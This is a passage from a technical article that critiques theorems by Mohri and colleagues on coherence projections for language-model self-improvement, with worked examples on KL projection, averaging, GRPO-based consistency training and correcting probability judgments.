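The improvement theorem guarantees progress only in the divergence used for the projection. A KL projection never increases log loss, but it can increase squared error, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The model from the earlier example gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 under one wording and 0.0001 under another. If the two wordings are equally common, the KL projection gives about 0.01 under both, while simple averaging gives 0.25. The table compares their losses, averaged over the two wordings.

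| Loss | Baseline | KL projection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss if "yes" is correct | 4.95 | 4.62 | 1.39 |
| Squared error if "yes" is correct | 0.625 | 0.980 | 0.562 |
| Log loss if "no" is correct | 0.347 | 0.010 | 0.288 |
| Squared error if "no" is correct | 0.125 | 0.0001 | 0.063 |

The KL projection reduces log loss by 0.337 nats whichever answer is correct, but it raises squared error by more than half if the correct answer is "yes". Averaging reduces both losses in both cases.

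### Averaging improves many losses at once

Mohri and colleagues prove in Theorem 16 that averaging improves every jointly convex divergence. Let q₁ and q₂ be the baseline's distributions for the two wordings, and let λ and 1 − λ be the wordings' shares of the traffic. A coherent reference model has one distribution p for both. Joint convexity implies that

B_F(p‖λq₁ + (1 − λ)q₂) ≤ λB_F(p‖q₁) + (1 − λ)B_F(p‖q₂)

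The left-hand side is the error of the average, and the right-hand side is the mean error of the baseline. Summing this inequality over all orbits proves the theorem. The average doesn't depend on F, so the same model improves squared error, log loss and every other jointly convex divergence.

This makes averaging a sensible choice for a developer who doesn't know which loss will matter. But it guarantees a smaller improvement in log loss, as the 0.8 and 0.1 example showed. In their follow-up paper, Mohri and colleagues call the geometric mean the ideal consensus and the arithmetic mean a robust relaxation.

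The proof keeps p fixed, so the divergence only needs to be convex in its second argument, which is a weaker condition than joint convexity. For example, the divergence generated by F(p) = Σ exp(pᵢ) is not jointly convex, but it is convex in its second argument for all probabilities, so averaging works there too.

The Itakura–Saito divergence, generated by −Σ log pᵢ, fails both conditions. Suppose the right probability of "yes" is 0.01, and the baseline gives 0.05 and 0.35 under two equally common wordings. Averaging them to 0.20 raises the mean divergence from 1.75 to 2.07. *Asymptotic behaviour of the composition of two prox operators*, a set of slides on algorithms that rely on joint convexity, likewise covers squared distance and KL divergence but notes that −log does not meet all of its assumptions.

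The average must also be a model the developer allows. Mohri and colleagues offer the alternative condition that swapping the two wordings turns every allowed model into an allowed model. If the wordings are equally common, this is enough, because the average is a half-and-half mixture of the baseline and its swapped version. But if three-quarters of users send the first wording, the average of 0.8 and 0.1 is 0.625. No mixture of (0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8) gives 0.625 under both wordings, so a convex class that meets the swapping condition may still exclude the average.

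### Preparing for the worst divergence

A developer could instead hedge across several divergences by choosing the coherent model whose largest divergence from the baseline is smallest. Mohri and colleagues show in Theorem 15 that this minimax choice can make a model worse.

Their example has three possible answers, A, B and C. The baseline gives A probability 1 under the first wording and B probability 1 under the second. The developer allows only coherent models that give A a probability of at most one half. Each of the two losses is half of a weighted sum of squared errors. All the weights are 1, except that the first loss gives weight M to the error in A's probability under the first wording, and the second gives weight M to the error in B's probability under the second wording.

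Consider a coherent model that gives A a probability of a and B the rest. Its two divergences from the baseline are

½[(M + 1)(1 − a)² + 2a²] and ½[2(1 − a)² + (M + 1)a²]

If M is greater than 1, the larger of the two is smallest at a = ½, and giving C some probability doesn't help, so the minimax model gives A and B 50% each.

Now suppose B is always correct. The baseline is completely wrong under the first wording and exactly right under the second, so its second loss is ½(1 + 1) = 1. The minimax model is off by one half on both A and B under both wordings, and its second loss is

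½(¼ + ¼ + ¼ + M/4) = (3 + M)/8

This exceeds 1 whenever M is greater than 5. At M = 13, the minimax model has a loss of 2, twice the baseline's. Projecting under the second loss alone would give B a probability of 87.5% and cut the loss to 0.125.

The minimax model in this example is the average of the baseline's two distributions. This does not contradict Theorem 16, because that theorem applies the same divergence to every wording, while the second loss here penalises an error about B more heavily under one wording than under the other. If both losses treated the wordings alike, both projections and the minimax model would be the average.

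The minimax choice can also fail without uneven weights. In the example with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.0001, suppose the developer wants to guard against both KL divergence and squared distance. At the KL projection, the KL divergence from the baseline is 0.337 and the squared distance is 0.240. The KL divergence is the larger of the two, and no other coherent model has a smaller one, so the minimax choice is the KL projection. As the table shows, this projection raises squared error from 0.625 to 0.980 if "yes" is correct.

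### Whether any other model could improve every loss

If the developer's model class excludes the average, some other coherent model might still improve every loss. Mohri and colleagues intend Theorem 18 to rule this out. The theorem covers a family of divergences that includes all the quadratic ones, which are squared distances that can weight and combine the answers in different ways. They conclude that only the average can improve every divergence in the family for every coherent reference model.

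However, they require the improvement to hold for every distribution of prompts, including those that put all the traffic on a single prompt. Suppose every user sends the first wording in the 0.8 and 0.1 example, and the reference model gives "yes" 0.8 under both wordings. The baseline has no error on this traffic, so a coherent model can match it only by giving 0.8. If every user sends the second wording and the reference gives 0.1, a coherent model must give 0.1 for the same reason. No coherent model can meet both requirements, and the average of the two values fails in both cases. The condition in Theorem 18 can therefore hold only if the baseline is already coherent.

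The conclusion is correct for a fixed distribution of prompts if there are at least three possible answers. We can show this with a quadratic loss that counts errors only in a direction in which the baseline's two distributions agree. If the reference model is the average of the two, the baseline has no error in that direction, so the candidate must match the average there. This leaves only candidates on the line through those two distributions.

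We can exclude the other candidates on that line by choosing a loss that counts only a small fraction ε of any difference along it. The gain from removing the baseline's disagreement is then proportional to ε². For some reference model, a candidate that differs from the average can have a disadvantage proportional to ε, which outweighs the gain when ε is small.

For yes-or-no questions, shared probabilities other than the average can also reduce squared error for every coherent reference. With equal traffic in the 0.8 and 0.1 example, any value between about 0.35 and 0.57 does so, including the KL projection at 0.4.

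By Theorem 19, no coherent model can improve everything if the family includes a divergence that is not jointly convex. As stated, this is trivially true because we can pick the baseline after seeing the candidate. We can use a coherent model other than the candidate as both the baseline and the reference, so the baseline has no error and the candidate must be worse. The same argument works for squared distance, so it doesn't depend on joint convexity. The useful idea in the proof is that averaging can fail when a divergence isn't convex in its second argument, as in the Itakura–Saito example.

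### The claim that coherence is necessary

Mohri and colleagues also make the much broader claim that coherence is "in a formal sense, necessary" for provable self-improvement. This would mean that any method with a similar guarantee is implicitly a coherence projection.

The argument begins with Theorem 27. Suppose a method turns the baseline π₀ into a model π̂ in the closed convex class Π, and the inequality from Theorem 8 holds for every reference model π* in Π, so the gain is always at least the distance moved. Mohri and colleagues look for ties, which are groups of prompts to which π̂ gives the same distribution. They define a "coherence set" of all the models in Π with those ties, and prove that π̂ is the projection of π₀ onto this set.

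The theorem is correct, but the coherence set does no work in it. By the three-point identity behind the Pythagorean inequality, the condition above is equivalent to

E⟨∇F(π̂) − ∇F(π₀), π* − π̂⟩ ≥ 0

for every π* in Π. This is exactly the condition for π̂ to be the closest member of Π to the baseline, so π̂ is the projection onto Π itself. It must then also be the closest member of any smaller set that contains it, including the one defined by its own ties.

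Suppose a developer thinks a model is overconfident and allows no "yes" probability above 0.95. On three unrelated questions, the baseline gives 0.99, 0.60 and 0.30. Projection changes these to 0.95, 0.60 and 0.30, and the inequality holds for every reference model that respects the cap. No two outputs are tied, so the coherence set is the entire class. If the second probability had been 0.97, the first two outputs would both be 0.95, but this tie would not be evidence that the questions mean the same thing.

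Even when two prompts mean the same thing, a method can satisfy the inequality without giving them equal answers. In an earlier example, projection onto the relaxed set, which allows some disagreement, changed the answers from 0.8 and 0.1 to about 0.65 and 0.21. The guarantee covers every reference model in that set.

In their follow-up paper, Mohri and colleagues use KL projection to enforce safety limits, rather than consistency, on a model's answers.

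Theorem 27 also implies that the method must leave the baseline unchanged if the baseline already belongs to Π. In that case, we can use the baseline as the reference model, and no model can be closer to the reference than the baseline itself, so the gain can't be positive. A guaranteed gain of this kind is possible only if the developer knows that the ideal model belongs to a set that excludes the baseline. The developer can define such a set by requiring consistency between paraphrases or by capping confidence.

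Once a developer has chosen a closed convex set, projecting onto it is still the only method that guarantees, for every reference in the set, a gain of at least the distance moved. This is a good reason to use projection after deciding to require coherence, but it doesn't justify that decision.

Methods with weaker guarantees are also possible. In the 0.8 and 0.1 example, averaging moves the model 0.352 nats in KL divergence but reduces log loss by only 0.260 nats if "no" is correct. Averaging therefore does not satisfy the inequality in Theorem 27, even though it reduces log loss for every coherent reference model.

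### The rigidity theorems

Mohri and colleagues try to strengthen their claim by considering methods that satisfy the inequality for many divergences and may produce a different output for each. They argue that these outputs must all have the same ties, a property they call rigidity.

A small change to one of their examples shows that this is false. The changed example has four equally common prompts, and the model class requires equal answers within two pairs, prompts 1 and 2 and prompts 3 and 4. The baseline's "yes" probabilities are 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5. Projection under squared distance gives 0.20 for the first pair and 0.70 for the second. Projection under negative entropy, which they apply to the "yes" probability alone, gives 0.173 and 0.671. The values differ, but both outputs have the same two ties.

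If the last two baseline probabilities are instead both 0.2, squared distance gives 0.20 for all four prompts, so they all tie. Negative entropy gives 0.173 for the first pair and 0.2 for the second, so the two pairs do not tie with each other. The two outputs are sure to share only the ties that the model class already required.

Theorem 28 avoids this counterexample by making an assumption that is almost impossible to satisfy. It starts from the output for one chosen divergence and records its ties. For every divergence in the family, it then assumes that there is a fixed positive gap γ such that

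E⟨∇F(π̂) − ∇F(π₀), π − π̂⟩ ≥ γ

for every allowed model π that lacks any of those ties. To test this assumption, take such a π and the output π̂ for the chosen divergence, and move a fraction t of the way from π̂ to π. The mixture is an allowed model, because the class is convex. It also lacks a tie for any positive t, because π̂ has the tie and π doesn't. But replacing π with the mixture multiplies the left-hand side by t, so it drops below γ when t is small enough.

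The assumption can therefore hold only if every allowed model already has the ties, in which case the conclusion is automatic. Mohri and colleagues suggest that the gap is likely to exist for sets with flat faces, such as the set of all probability distributions over the answers. The argument above rules this out, because it requires only that the set be convex. In their toy example illustrating the theorem, the model class imposes the tie, and they acknowledge that the assumption holds only vacuously.

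Theorem 29 replaces the gap with the assumption that the model class is affine. Its conclusion is that we can divide the prompts into groups such that, for every divergence, all prompts in a group get the same output. We can always do this by putting each prompt in its own group, so the theorem is true but doesn't require any two prompts to get the same output.

Its proof relies on Theorem 30, which covers generators with continuous second derivatives. The proof of Theorem 30 supposes that two generators give different outputs and derives a contradiction. If that proof were valid, every generator would give the same output, but in the original four-prompt example the first pair gets 0.20 under one generator and 0.173 under the other.

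Read literally, the theorem doesn't cover the four-prompt example. An affine set with more than one member contains an entire line, which eventually leaves the range from 0 to 1, so an affine class of probability models can have only one member, and all outputs would trivially be the same. Mohri and colleagues still use the example to illustrate the theorem. They take the part of an affine set where all the probabilities are valid, but the proof fails for such classes.

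The error is in how the proof approximates gradients. The proof estimates the change in ∇F between the baseline and the output by multiplying the distance between them by the curvature of F at the output. This is accurate only over short distances. Between 0.1 and 0.173, the gradient of negative entropy changes by 0.549, but the estimate is 0.423. The proof then changes the curvature in a tiny region around the output. This changes the estimate but hardly affects the gradients, and the proof wrongly treats the change in the estimate as a change in the gradients.

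The follow-up paper by Mohri and colleagues derives its training methods from a different argument, so those methods don't depend on these theorems. The paper has no section on necessity or rigidity.

### Guarantees that don't rely on coherence

Other researchers have analysed self-improvement without requiring equal answers to equivalent prompts. Huang and colleagues analysed a model that acts as its own verifier during training. *A Task-centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) studies a method that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own outputs that pass a reward check. It derives finite-sample guarantees for the expected reward. As the model improves, more of its outputs pass the check, so the next round has more training data, but the gains eventually level off.

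These theories don't contradict Theorem 27, because they measure improvement differently and a reward check can also supply outside information. But they show that a provable guarantee doesn't have to come from consistency between prompts. The theory of Qiu and colleagues is closer to the necessity claim, but its notion of coherence is broader and covers a model's behavior across all contexts, so it can't establish that a model must give equal answers to paraphrases in order to improve.

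## Turning the projection into a training procedure

With two wordings and two answers, the projection takes a few lines of arithmetic, but nobody can compute it exactly for a real language model. In their follow-up paper, Mohri and colleagues replace it with a reinforcement-learning procedure that needs only samples of the model's replies. This procedure can make the answers to different wordings more similar, but mainly by making the model more certain of whichever answer is already most common, an effect the improvement theorem doesn't cover.

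### Why the exact projection is out of reach

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments can write 10^500 different replies of 100 fragments each. To project its full replies, a developer would have to average the logarithms of the probabilities of all these replies and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Requiring only the final answers to agree shortens the list, but so many texts end in the same answer that a developer can only estimate its probability by sampling. If 26 out of 32 sampled replies end in "yes", its probability is roughly 0.8. The answer-level projection then multiplies the probability of each text by

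c(z) / ν₀(z | x)

where z is the text's answer, ν₀(z | x) is the baseline's probability for that answer, and c is the distribution that all the wordings should share. In the 0.8 and 0.1 example, c gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, so every text that ends in "yes" becomes half as likely under the first wording and four times as likely under the second.

But a developer can't set these probabilities directly, because they depend on the network's weights, which also determine the replies to other prompts. Training can only adjust the weights in small steps that make some sampled texts more likely and others less likely. The developer must therefore score each sampled text so that training on the scores leads to the projected model.

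### An objective for answers

Mohri and colleagues start from a more general problem, which they call answer-level fine-tuning. The developer wants the model's answer distribution ν_π to have some property, and also wants the model to stay close to the baseline. The task is to minimise

E[R(ν_π(x)) + β KL(π(x)‖π₀(x))]

Here R is a convex function that is small when the answers have the desired property, and β is a positive number that sets the weight of the KL penalty. The penalty compares whole texts, so it also discourages needless changes to the reasoning.

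To enforce consistency, R has to depend on the answer distributions for all the wordings in an orbit. R is zero if these distributions are equal and infinite otherwise. Only coherent models then have a finite objective, and the one that minimizes it is the exact KL projection.

Mohri and colleagues argue that estimating the gradient of R directly from samples is too noisy to be practical, because you can't tell from a single text how many others lead to the same answer.

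### Rewriting the objective as a game

Their solution uses Fenchel duality, a standard tool in convex optimisation. The graph of a convex function never falls below any of its tangents, and at each point it touches one of them. We can therefore calculate R(ν) as the greatest height that any tangent reaches at ν:

R(ν) = max over u of [Σ u(z) ν(z) − R*(u)]

The list u contains the tangent's slope for each answer z, and R*(u) sets the tangent's height. Adding the same constant to every slope changes nothing, because the probabilities in ν sum to 1. We can choose this constant so that u(z) = −β log q(z), where q is a probability distribution over answers.

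Write a(y) for the final answer of a text y. The sum over answers then turns into an average over texts:

Σ u(z) ν_π(z | x) = −β E[log q(a(y))], with y drawn from π(x)

To estimate the right-hand side, we only have to sample some texts and look up q for their answers. Nobody has to add up the probabilities of all the texts that share an answer. Substituting this into the objective gives

G(π, q) = E[β KL(π(x)‖π₀(x)) − β log q(a(y)) − Ψ(q)]

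where Ψ(q) stands for R*(−β log q). Minimising the original objective is the same as choosing π to make G as small as possible when, for each π, q makes G as large as possible. Mohri and colleagues call this a distributional alignment game, with the model π as one player and the auxiliary target q as the other.

If q is fixed, Ψ(q) is a constant and we can ignore it. What remains, apart from the factor β, is

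Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / (π₀(y | x) · q(a(y)))]

This is a KL divergence, up to a constant, so it is smallest when π is proportional to the denominator. The result is the policy step ("policy" is the usual word for a model in reinforcement learning):

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · q(a(y))

The step makes a text more or less likely depending only on its answer, so texts with the same answer keep their relative probabilities. If a developer knows the reward r for each answer, the best target is fixed and proportional to exp(r/β). The game then reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

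### The policy step is not the projection

For consistency, Mohri and colleagues give the normalised geometric mean of the answer distributions as the target. In the example, this means that q("yes") is 0.4. The policy step then gives these "yes" probabilities:

- original wording: 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73
- paraphrase: 0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.07

The exact projection gives 0.4 for both. The finished model's distribution over answers should be the geometric mean, but the policy step multiplies that mean by the baseline's own probabilities, which restores the disagreement.

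No other shared target would do better unless it ruled out one answer completely, because multiplying by q changes the odds of "yes" by the same factor under both wordings. The baseline's odds are 4 to 1 under one wording and 1 to 9 under the other, so the first are 36 times the second both before and after the step.

The game can produce the exact projection only if each wording has its own target. In the example, q("yes") must be 1/7 for the original and 6/7 for the paraphrase. The first target divides the odds by 6 and the second multiplies them by 6, so both wordings end at odds of 2 to 3, a probability of 0.4. In general, each wording's target must be proportional to c(z)/ν₀(z | x), the factor from the exact projection.

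### Three consensus targets

The game also has a target step, which finds the q that maximises G for the current model. If consistency must be exact, R is infinite while the wordings disagree, so this maximum doesn't exist. Mohri and colleagues instead combine the model's current answers into a consensus target, and compare three ways of doing so.

They consider the geometric mean ideal in theory but impractical, for two reasons. First, rescaling it requires a sum over all possible answers. Second, if we treat each sampled answer as its own distribution, the product is zero everywhere unless all the samples agree. The second problem is less serious if we first calculate the answer frequencies for each wording and then average their logarithms. An answer that never appears under one of the wordings still gets zero probability, but a question with a few common answers would often have a usable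 target.

The arithmetic mean is the frequency of each answer in the pooled samples. It keeps every answer that appears at least once, but spreads the probability out when the wordings produce different answers.

The majority vote gives the most common answer a probability of 1. Mohri and colleagues choose it for their algorithm to make the model more decisive. They describe it as a heuristic and note that, with few samples, the most common answer can change from one batch to the next.

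With two equally common wordings and only two possible answers, all three targets favor the same answer. With three answers they can differ, as in this example:

| Distribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Paraphrase | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Geometric mean | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The geometric mean favors B, the only answer plausible under both wordings, while the arithmetic mean ranks it last. A wins the vote only if the samples closely match the true probabilities. With 64 replies, sampling noise would largely determine the winner.

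Repeating the two steps doesn't turn any of these targets into the projection. The next table shows the "yes" probabilities in the 0.8 and 0.1 example if we recompute the target from the current model each time and then apply the exact policy step to the baseline.

| Target | After one round | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.73 and 0.07 | both approach 0 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.77 and 0.08 | 0.72 and 0.07 |
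| Majority vote | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Exact projection | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.40 and 0.40 |

With the arithmetic mean as the target, the procedure converges while the model's answers to different wordings still disagree almost as much as at the start. The other two targets eliminate the disagreement, but only because the model stops answering "yes".

### Scoring each reply against its group

To train a network towards a target, Mohri and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method from the 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of replies and gives each a reward. It then calculates the advantage of each reply:

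Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training raises the probability of replies with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative advantages. It also applies a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which here is the baseline. If six of eight replies to a prompt get a reward of 1 and two get 0, the six each have an advantage of 0.58 and the two each have −1.73. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes only the penalty.

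Older methods train a second network to predict the reward. *OR Else* (2026) explains that comparing replies within a group makes that network unnecessary. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than related methods, because a reply's advantage depends entirely on the other replies in the group.

In the policy step, a reply y should get a reward of log q(a(y)), the logarithm of its answer's probability under the target, because maximising the average reward minus the KL divergence from π₀ gives the distribution π₀(y | x) · q(a(y)), after rescaling.

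This only works if the reward is β log q, where β is the weight of the penalty. Mohri and colleagues use this scaling in their derivation, but their general algorithm uses log q without the β. Their experiments use a weight of 0.02. With that weight, an unscaled reward would raise q to the 50th power in the policy step, making even a slight preference overwhelming.

Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the scale again. If there are only two answers, the advantages depend on which has the higher reward and how often each occurs, but not on how much the rewards differ. A target of 0.4 for "yes" therefore produces the same advantages as a target of 0.01, so GRPO turns every soft consensus on a yes-or-no question into a majority vote.

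Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out where this kind of training comes to rest. They found that its resting point is not the policy step's distribution, partly because of the division by the standard deviation and partly because the usual KL penalty behaves like the divergence in the opposite order, KL(π₀‖π). For a question with two answers and a large group, the answer with the higher reward ends up with a probability of at least

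1 / (1 + β²)

With β = 0.02, this is 99.96% for any nonzero baseline probability of that answer. Removing the division and correcting the penalty would restore the form of the policy step.

A different reward could bring the model much closer to the projection. Mohri and colleagues mention the reward log Q(z) − log ν_π(z | x) in their section on making answers more diverse, but they don't use it for consistency. It pushes a model's answers towards a chosen distribution Q, and its second term lowers the reward for answers that the model already gives often. If Q is the geometric mean, the KL weight is 0.02 and training doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the best "yes" probabilities in the example are 0.41 and 0.39.

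### Coherence-GRPO

Coherence-GRPO is the version for questions with answers that a program can extract and compare, such as mathematics problems. It works as follows:

```
repeat:
    take a batch of questions
    for each question x in the batch:
        x' = a paraphrase of x
        sample K replies to x and K replies to x'
        z* = the most common final answer among all 2K replies
        for each of the 2K replies:
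            reward = 1 if its final answer is z*, otherwise 0
        for each of the 2K replies:
            advantage = (reward - mean reward) / (standard deviation + ε)
    update the network with GRPO on all the replies
```

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The rewards are 1 and 0 because the logarithm of a majority-vote target would be minus infinity for every answer except the winner.

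The follow-up paper is inconsistent about what the target combines. Both of its consistency algorithms, as listed, pool the replies to a question and to one paraphrase of it, and in the main text the reward depends on the consensus of the whole orbit. The paper also describes experiments with paired prompts and 32 replies to each. But its appendix on consensus targets, which is part of the supporting theory, analyses K samples drawn for a single input, as does *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*.

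This difference determines whether training makes the wordings agree. In the example where the probabilities of "yes" are 0.8 and 0.1, separate votes would select "yes" for the original wording and "no" for the paraphrase. Training would then push the probabilities towards 1 and 0, which makes the contradiction worse. With pooled votes, "yes" gets 45% of the votes on average, so "no" usually wins for both wordings. In a pool of 64 replies, "yes" would still win about one vote in ten by chance.

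### Pairwise-GRPO

For open-ended questions, Mohri and colleagues propose Pairwise-GRPO. It uses a function d(y, y′) to measure the disagreement between two replies on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of extracting answers. In their experiments on trivia questions, they compared replies using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate network computes to represent the meaning of a text.

The algorithm again pools the replies to a question and its paraphrase. The reward of a reply is its average agreement with the pool:

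R(y) = average of 1 − d(y, y′) over all replies y′ in the pool

Mohri and colleagues derive this reward from the gradient of the average disagreement between two randomly drawn replies. This disagreement, discussed in the section on convex sets, is lowest when a model is certain, so the reward favors certainty as well as consistency. Half of the comparisons are between replies to the same wording, and these contribute only to certainty.

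If d is 0 for matching answers and 1 for all others, a reply's reward is the share of the pool that gives its answer. With two answers, the advantages are the same as in Coherence-GRPO. In the three-answer example, the rewards are about 0.36 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.35 for C. GRPO turns these into advantages of 0.80, −1.55 and 0.46, so it encourages A and C and discourages B, the answer that the geometric mean favored. Coherence-GRPO would encourage only the answer that wins the vote.

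Other researchers had already used GRPO to train models to reply consistently to paraphrased prompts. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) presents Paraphrased Set GRPO, which rewards a reply for being similar to the replies to the other paraphrases. It was designed for systems that look up documents before they answer, and it can also reward accuracy when correct answers are available. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) likewise treats equivalent prompts as one group, and applies this to advice about jobs and investments.

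### Agreement through certainty

A model that gives "yes" a probability of 60% under every wording is already coherent, so projection would leave it unchanged. But Coherence-GRPO would train it towards 100%, because "yes" usually wins the vote and "no" then gets a lower reward.

In the 0.8 and 0.1 example, training does close the gap if it continues for long enough and "no" keeps winning the vote. Vojnovic and Yun's formula then gives a probability of "yes" below 0.04% under both wordings. Their formula applies to groups of replies to a single prompt, whereas Coherence-GRPO standardises the rewards across both wordings. The same calculation for a pooled group also gives probabilities below 0.04%.

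Real training stops much earlier. Mohri and colleagues trained for 3,200 steps with at most two pairs of questions per step, and GSM8K has about 7,500 training questions, so the model saw most questions no more than once. Any large change in its answers to a particular question must come mostly from training on other questions, an effect that the analysis of a single prompt doesn't describe.

Sharpening is useful if the most common answer is usually right. *Label-free steering* (2026) proves that if the correct answer leads every other by a margin Δ, the chance that a vote among G samples misses it is at most

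(number of possible answers − 1) × exp(−GΔ²/2)

With two answers and a lead of 10 percentage points, about 600 samples bring this limit down to 5%. If the leading answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to choose it. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these two sources of error, the noise in a small sample and the bias of the model's true majority. Pooling answers across paraphrases can help with the bias when the model favors the right answer on one wording more strongly than it favors the wrong answer on the other.

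Errors can also build up during training. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a model trained with GRPO on its own majority votes improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly. The votes had been getting less accurate before the collapse, and performance stabilised when the researchers excluded the wrong ones. *Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao et al., 2026) also warns that such methods can settle on a popular wrong answer. Coherence-GRPO uses the same kind of reward, but neither paper tested it.

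### Which guarantees survive

The equivalence between the original objective and the game holds for any convex R, including the exact consistency requirement. But Mohri and colleagues also give minimising entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are, as an example of a consistency goal. Entropy is concave, so the theorem doesn't cover that goal, even though it is closer to what a majority vote encourages.

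They also state that alternating between the best q and the best π is guaranteed to converge if G is strictly convex in one player's choice and strictly concave in the other's. This isn't true in general. For example, if one player chooses x to minimise x²/2 + 2xy − y²/2 and the other chooses y to maximise it, the best x is −2y and the best y is 2x. Starting from y = 1, the choices of y are then −4, 16, −64 and so on, which move further and further from the equilibrium at zero.

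Small steps are safer. Under standard conditions, if both players use a suitable no-regret algorithm, the average of their choices over T steps approaches the equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T. But each question has its own target, so convergence requires visiting the same question many times. *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* points out that training on mathematics problems rarely repeats a question often enough.

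For the arithmetic mean, Mohri and colleagues prove that using it in place of the geometric mean reduces the improvement in log loss by at most

2LB · E[H²]

H² is a generalised squared Hellinger distance between the wordings' distributions, and L and B limit the slopes of the log loss and the log probabilities. In the 0.8 and 0.1 example, H² is 0.293 and the full improvement is 0.347 nats, so the bound guarantees a gain only if LB is below 0.59. The slope of a log probability is never less than 1, so the bound guarantees no gain here, even though averaging does reduce the log loss, as we saw earlier. The theorem also assumes a projection onto the mean, which the policy step doesn't perform.

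Estimating the arithmetic mean from a small group of K samples adds another error, because the logarithm of an estimated frequency is on average lower than the logarithm of the true frequency. *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* calculates that the reward log(count/K) is too low by about (1 − q)/(2Kq) for an answer with probability q, which would discourage rare answers. It proposes replacing the logarithm with a precomputed table that gives a reward for each possible count.

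However, that calculation treats the count as independent of the reply being rewarded. In the algorithm, the group used for the count includes the reply itself, so the reply's answer has a count of at least one. This reverses the direction of the error. With 16 samples, a reply whose answer has a true probability of 5% gets an average reward of about −2.32 instead of the correct −3.00, which encourages the rare answer too much. The majority vote doesn't use a logarithm, so it avoids both errors.

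With the majority vote, the reward for certainty removes projection's worst-case protection, so there is no longer any guarantee about log loss. If "yes" is correct in the 0.8 and 0.1 example and training reaches the resting point that Vojnovic and Yun describe, the average log loss rises from 1.263 nats to at least 7.8. Accuracy still rose in Mohri and colleagues' experiments on mathematics because the models' common answers were often right.

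### Two older routes

Developers were training models to give consistent predictions long before these algorithms existed. Mohri and colleagues name Unsupervised Data Augmentation, a 2020 method by Xie and colleagues, as a close practical version of their idea. It trains a classifier on a few labelled examples and adds a penalty for unlabelled ones, the KL divergence between the model's predictions for an example and for an altered version of it. Each update treats the prediction for the original as fixed and moves only the other one. In the 0.8 and 0.1 example, the penalty on its own would pull the paraphrase's prediction towards 0.8, which helps only if the model handles the original wording better. The method has no term that keeps the model close to a baseline. It relies on the labelled examples to stop the model from giving every input the same prediction, and the improvement theorem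 doesn't apply to it.

*Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2010) introduced posterior regularization, which is closer to projection. It is for models with hidden variables, such as the part of speech of each word in an unlabelled text. The developer states constraints that the model's predictions about these variables should satisfy on average, for example that a sentence should contain at least one verb. Training then alternates between two steps. The first finds the distribution q that satisfies the constraints and has the smallest KL divergence from the model's current predictions. The second updates the model to fit q and the observed data. Both steps improve the same combined objective, so if each is exact, no round can make it worse. In the yes-or-no example, the first step would give 0.4 for both wordings, and the second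 would train the model towards 0.4 directly, without multiplying by the baseline's preferences again. This is essentially the two-step projection with a neural network in the second step. If the network could match q exactly, the improvement theorem's guarantee would hold in full. If it only comes close, the developer can at least measure how much disagreement is left.

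## Correcting a set of probability judgments after the model has answered

Training a network can only approximate the projection, but software can compute it exactly for a short list of stated probabilities. After the model answers, the software changes the numbers as little as possible to make them obey the rules of probability. The guarantee is stronger than the one for paraphrases, because the corrected numbers get a better total score however the questions turn out. However, the improvement is often tiny, and it may be on a question the user doesn't care about.

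### Possible worlds as corners

Suppose a model states the probabilities of "it will rain tomorrow" and "it will not rain tomorrow". We can write its answers as a list of two numbers, and each possible state of the world as a list with 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Rain is (1, 0) and no rain is (0, 1), while (1, 1) and (0, 0) are impossible.

A list of probabilities is coherent if some probability distribution over the possible worlds produces it. Each world gives a list of 1s and 0s, with 1 for a statement that is true in that world and 0 for one that is false. The probability of a statement is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true, so a coherent list is a weighted average of the worlds' lists. The coherent lists therefore form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces, whose corners are the worlds' lists. For "rain" and "no rain", the polytope is the line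 segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). For "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy", it is a tetrahedron with corners (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), as Hess and Levine (2024) show in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*.

We can also describe the polytope by the rules that its members satisfy. These are the most common ones:

- **Negation:** P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- **"Or":** P(A or B) is at least as large as P(A) and P(B), and no larger than 1 or P(A) + P(B). If the model also states P(A and B), then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).
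- **Implication:** if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B).

These rules are all linear, unlike the multiplication rule for conditional probabilities, which we saw earlier does not define a convex set.

### The rain example

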